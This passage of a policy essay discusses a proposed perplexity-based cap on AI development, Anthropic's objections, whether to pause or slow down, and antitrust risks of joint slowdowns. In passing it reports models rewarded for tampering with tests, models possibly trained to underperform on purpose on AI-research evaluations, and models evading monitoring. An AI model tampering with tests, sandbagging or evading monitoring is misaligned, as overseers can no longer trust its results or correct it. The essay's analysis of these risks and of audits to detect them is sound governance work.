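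They would apply the limits even to a perfectly aligned machine, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Faisal (2026) also highlights this line in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The reasoning is close to Aguirre's argument that the owner of an obedient superintelligence would be like a chief executive too slow to run her own company. A year after Aguirre made that argument, a company trying to build superintelligence has adopted much of it.

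OpenAI suggests basing a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many methods of modern AI mostly use the intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of text.

Suppose a model reads a sentence one word at a time and, before seeing each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gives the actual next word a 50% chance each time, its perplexity is 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely words. If it gives the actual word 25% each time, its perplexity is 4. For a mixture, one multiplies the probabilities and takes the appropriate root. A model that gives two successive words 50% and 12.5% has a typical probability of

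√(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.25,

so its perplexity is again 4. A lower figure is better. Researchers usually quote the logarithm, called log-perplexity or "pretraining loss", which is 0.69 for a perplexity of 2 and 1.39 for a perplexity of 4.

The log-perplexities in the table are Pachocki's, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other columns follow from these values if the logarithms are natural, as is usual. Models work with "tokens", which are words or pieces of words.

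| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| The range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Going from 40% to 47% matters so much because most tokens are easy enough for even a weak model to get right. The remaining gains come from harder tokens, such as the last line of a calculation, which a model can predict reliably only if it can do the calculation. At the pace Cotra and Denain reported for OpenAI's models since February, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, so developers who wanted a limit above that range would have to agree on it very soon.

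One clear advantage of limiting perplexity rather than computing power is that the limit takes account of better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP that Aguirre proposed in 2025 would not have stopped any of these models, but a limit on perplexity could have.

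### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's figures, published Anthropic's own, and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thinks a limit on pretraining loss has three serious drawbacks.

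Loss doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining, including through reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. Kaplan compares the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on an index of general ability, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives the numbers. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 is the stronger model.

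Companies could also cheat to stay within the limit, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no less useful. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any word containing that letter, so if the word "zebra" appeared once in the test, its perplexity would be infinite, even though it could still be brilliant at physics.

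Kaplan also worries that the limit would make AI more dangerous. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with the wrong aims. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise, and evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. A faulty environment might reward a model for tampering with a test instead of solving the problem.

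Ivanov has estimated how much the first of these objections matters. He compared 19 models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an ability index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best scores overall rose by 13.3. A cap on perplexity would therefore leave at least 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). That is a large slowdown compared with Anthropic's six weeks, but it is probably the largest a cap could achieve, because companies would work harder on everything the cap did not cover. Ivanov also cautions that the result may not hold for closed frontier models.

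OpenAI's own history is less encouraging. Its figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have affected the larger GPT-4.5 but hardly any of OpenAI's other progress until late 2025. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement. Scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens and which data it uses, so a regulator could not directly compare different companies' scores. Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, which makes it hard to know where a safe limit would be.

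Kaplan would keep the measure and also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This seems right, because a company that evades one measure might still be caught by another. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly argues that monitoring and AI's share of the research deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores. But a company could train its models to do badly on a test of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on such tasks and seeing whether hidden ability emerged.

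Even a perfect measure would leave most of OpenAI's proposal unfinished. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to companies that broke it. Perplexity also doesn't provide the comparison with people that Altman and Brockman want. It measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, which is not how people judge a physicist's ability, so developers would still have to decide which score makes an AI too much more capable than a physicist.

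### Stop now or slow down?

Lifland supports much of what Amodei proposes but thinks companies should stop AI research and development as soon as possible. He argues that researchers will need many years to make the risk from superintelligence very small, and more than a year or two to know with high confidence how to align it, even if AI helps them. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time researchers need, so he thinks the United States cannot get that time by slowing down alone and needs an agreement with China.

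An immediate pause would gain some time and show China that the Americans were serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, along the lines of AI 2040 or the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues. It would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China.

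Amodei considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers train their models, how well they can see what the models are doing, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

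These reasons are stronger objections to a permanent or one-sided halt than to Lifland's plan. If China joined an agreement, it would not be free to build superintelligence first. The delay would lead to deaths, but the benefits would still come. And if safety depends on careful work, people might need a pause to do it. The main disagreement is over how long that work will take. If Amodei is right that careful companies can make the risk very small while they continue to build, pausing means giving up a lot to gain time they hardly need. If the work will take many years, six weeks and a 90-day rule are far too little.

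Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it. In June, Anthropic had said that the world would benefit from having the option to pause. That is compatible with Amodei's position, since one can want the option without wanting to use it yet. But if a pause is infeasible mainly because nobody can verify it, that is a reason to develop ways of verifying it faster.

A weakness of Lifland's plan is that a pause would use up the American lead, which Amodei puts at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, while diplomats talked. If the talks failed after nine months, the Americans might resume level with China or behind it, and would have less room for caution than before. The plan works much better if China would rather copy a pause than exploit one. In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, that depends on how bad and how likely a government thinks a catastrophe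 would be. The Qiushi essay is slight evidence that some Chinese leaders might think it bad enough. A shorter pause, combined with an immediate offer to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, would test whether China would copy a pause while using up less of the lead.

Amodei relies instead on what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Anthropic has also followed another company's lead. OpenAI published its perplexity figures on 22 November, others urged Anthropic to do the same, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on 4 December.

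Companies will readily copy something as easy to produce as a chart, but they are much less likely to copy a long delay, because each one gains if only the others wait. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how good the safety at the top is, and Mowshowitz considers it woefully inadequate.

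### Money, rivals and competition law

Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public offering of shares on record eleven days before it announced the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The new shareholders presumably expect the company to keep growing, which gives its managers a strong reason to keep releasing better models. Yet the shares rose on news of the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This suggests that a company can take modest precautions without frightening investors, but it is also consistent with investors thinking the delay would cost very little. A year without new models, while OpenAI and Google kept improving theirs, would be a much harder test of investors' patience.

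Competition limits even a chief executive with patient investors. A company that leads its rivals by three months and pauses for six will restart about three months behind them. It may also have lost customers, and its example will have less influence. OpenAI's September pause shows that a company will accept some of these losses after a frightening incident. Accepting them because of a danger that has not yet appeared is harder, and the AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down matters most late in an intelligence explosion, when the competitive value of another month is likely to be highest.

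The companies could slow down together, but that may be illegal. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to give their customers less, and a joint pause would be such an agreement, whatever its motive. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

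The suit may fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to prefer separate promises to a joint one. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as limits each developer could adopt individually. Separate promises are legally safer but weaker, because any company can drop its own when a rival pulls ahead.

A law would avoid much of this trouble, because companies that obey the same statute are not conspiring with one another, and none loses its place to an American rival by obeying. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The next Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats take control of both houses in January and their leaders have joined the calls for a bill. Casar's ban on recursive self-improvement and Amodei's waiting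 period both aim to stop AI from building its own successors too quickly for people to follow, so the same people might support both. Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.
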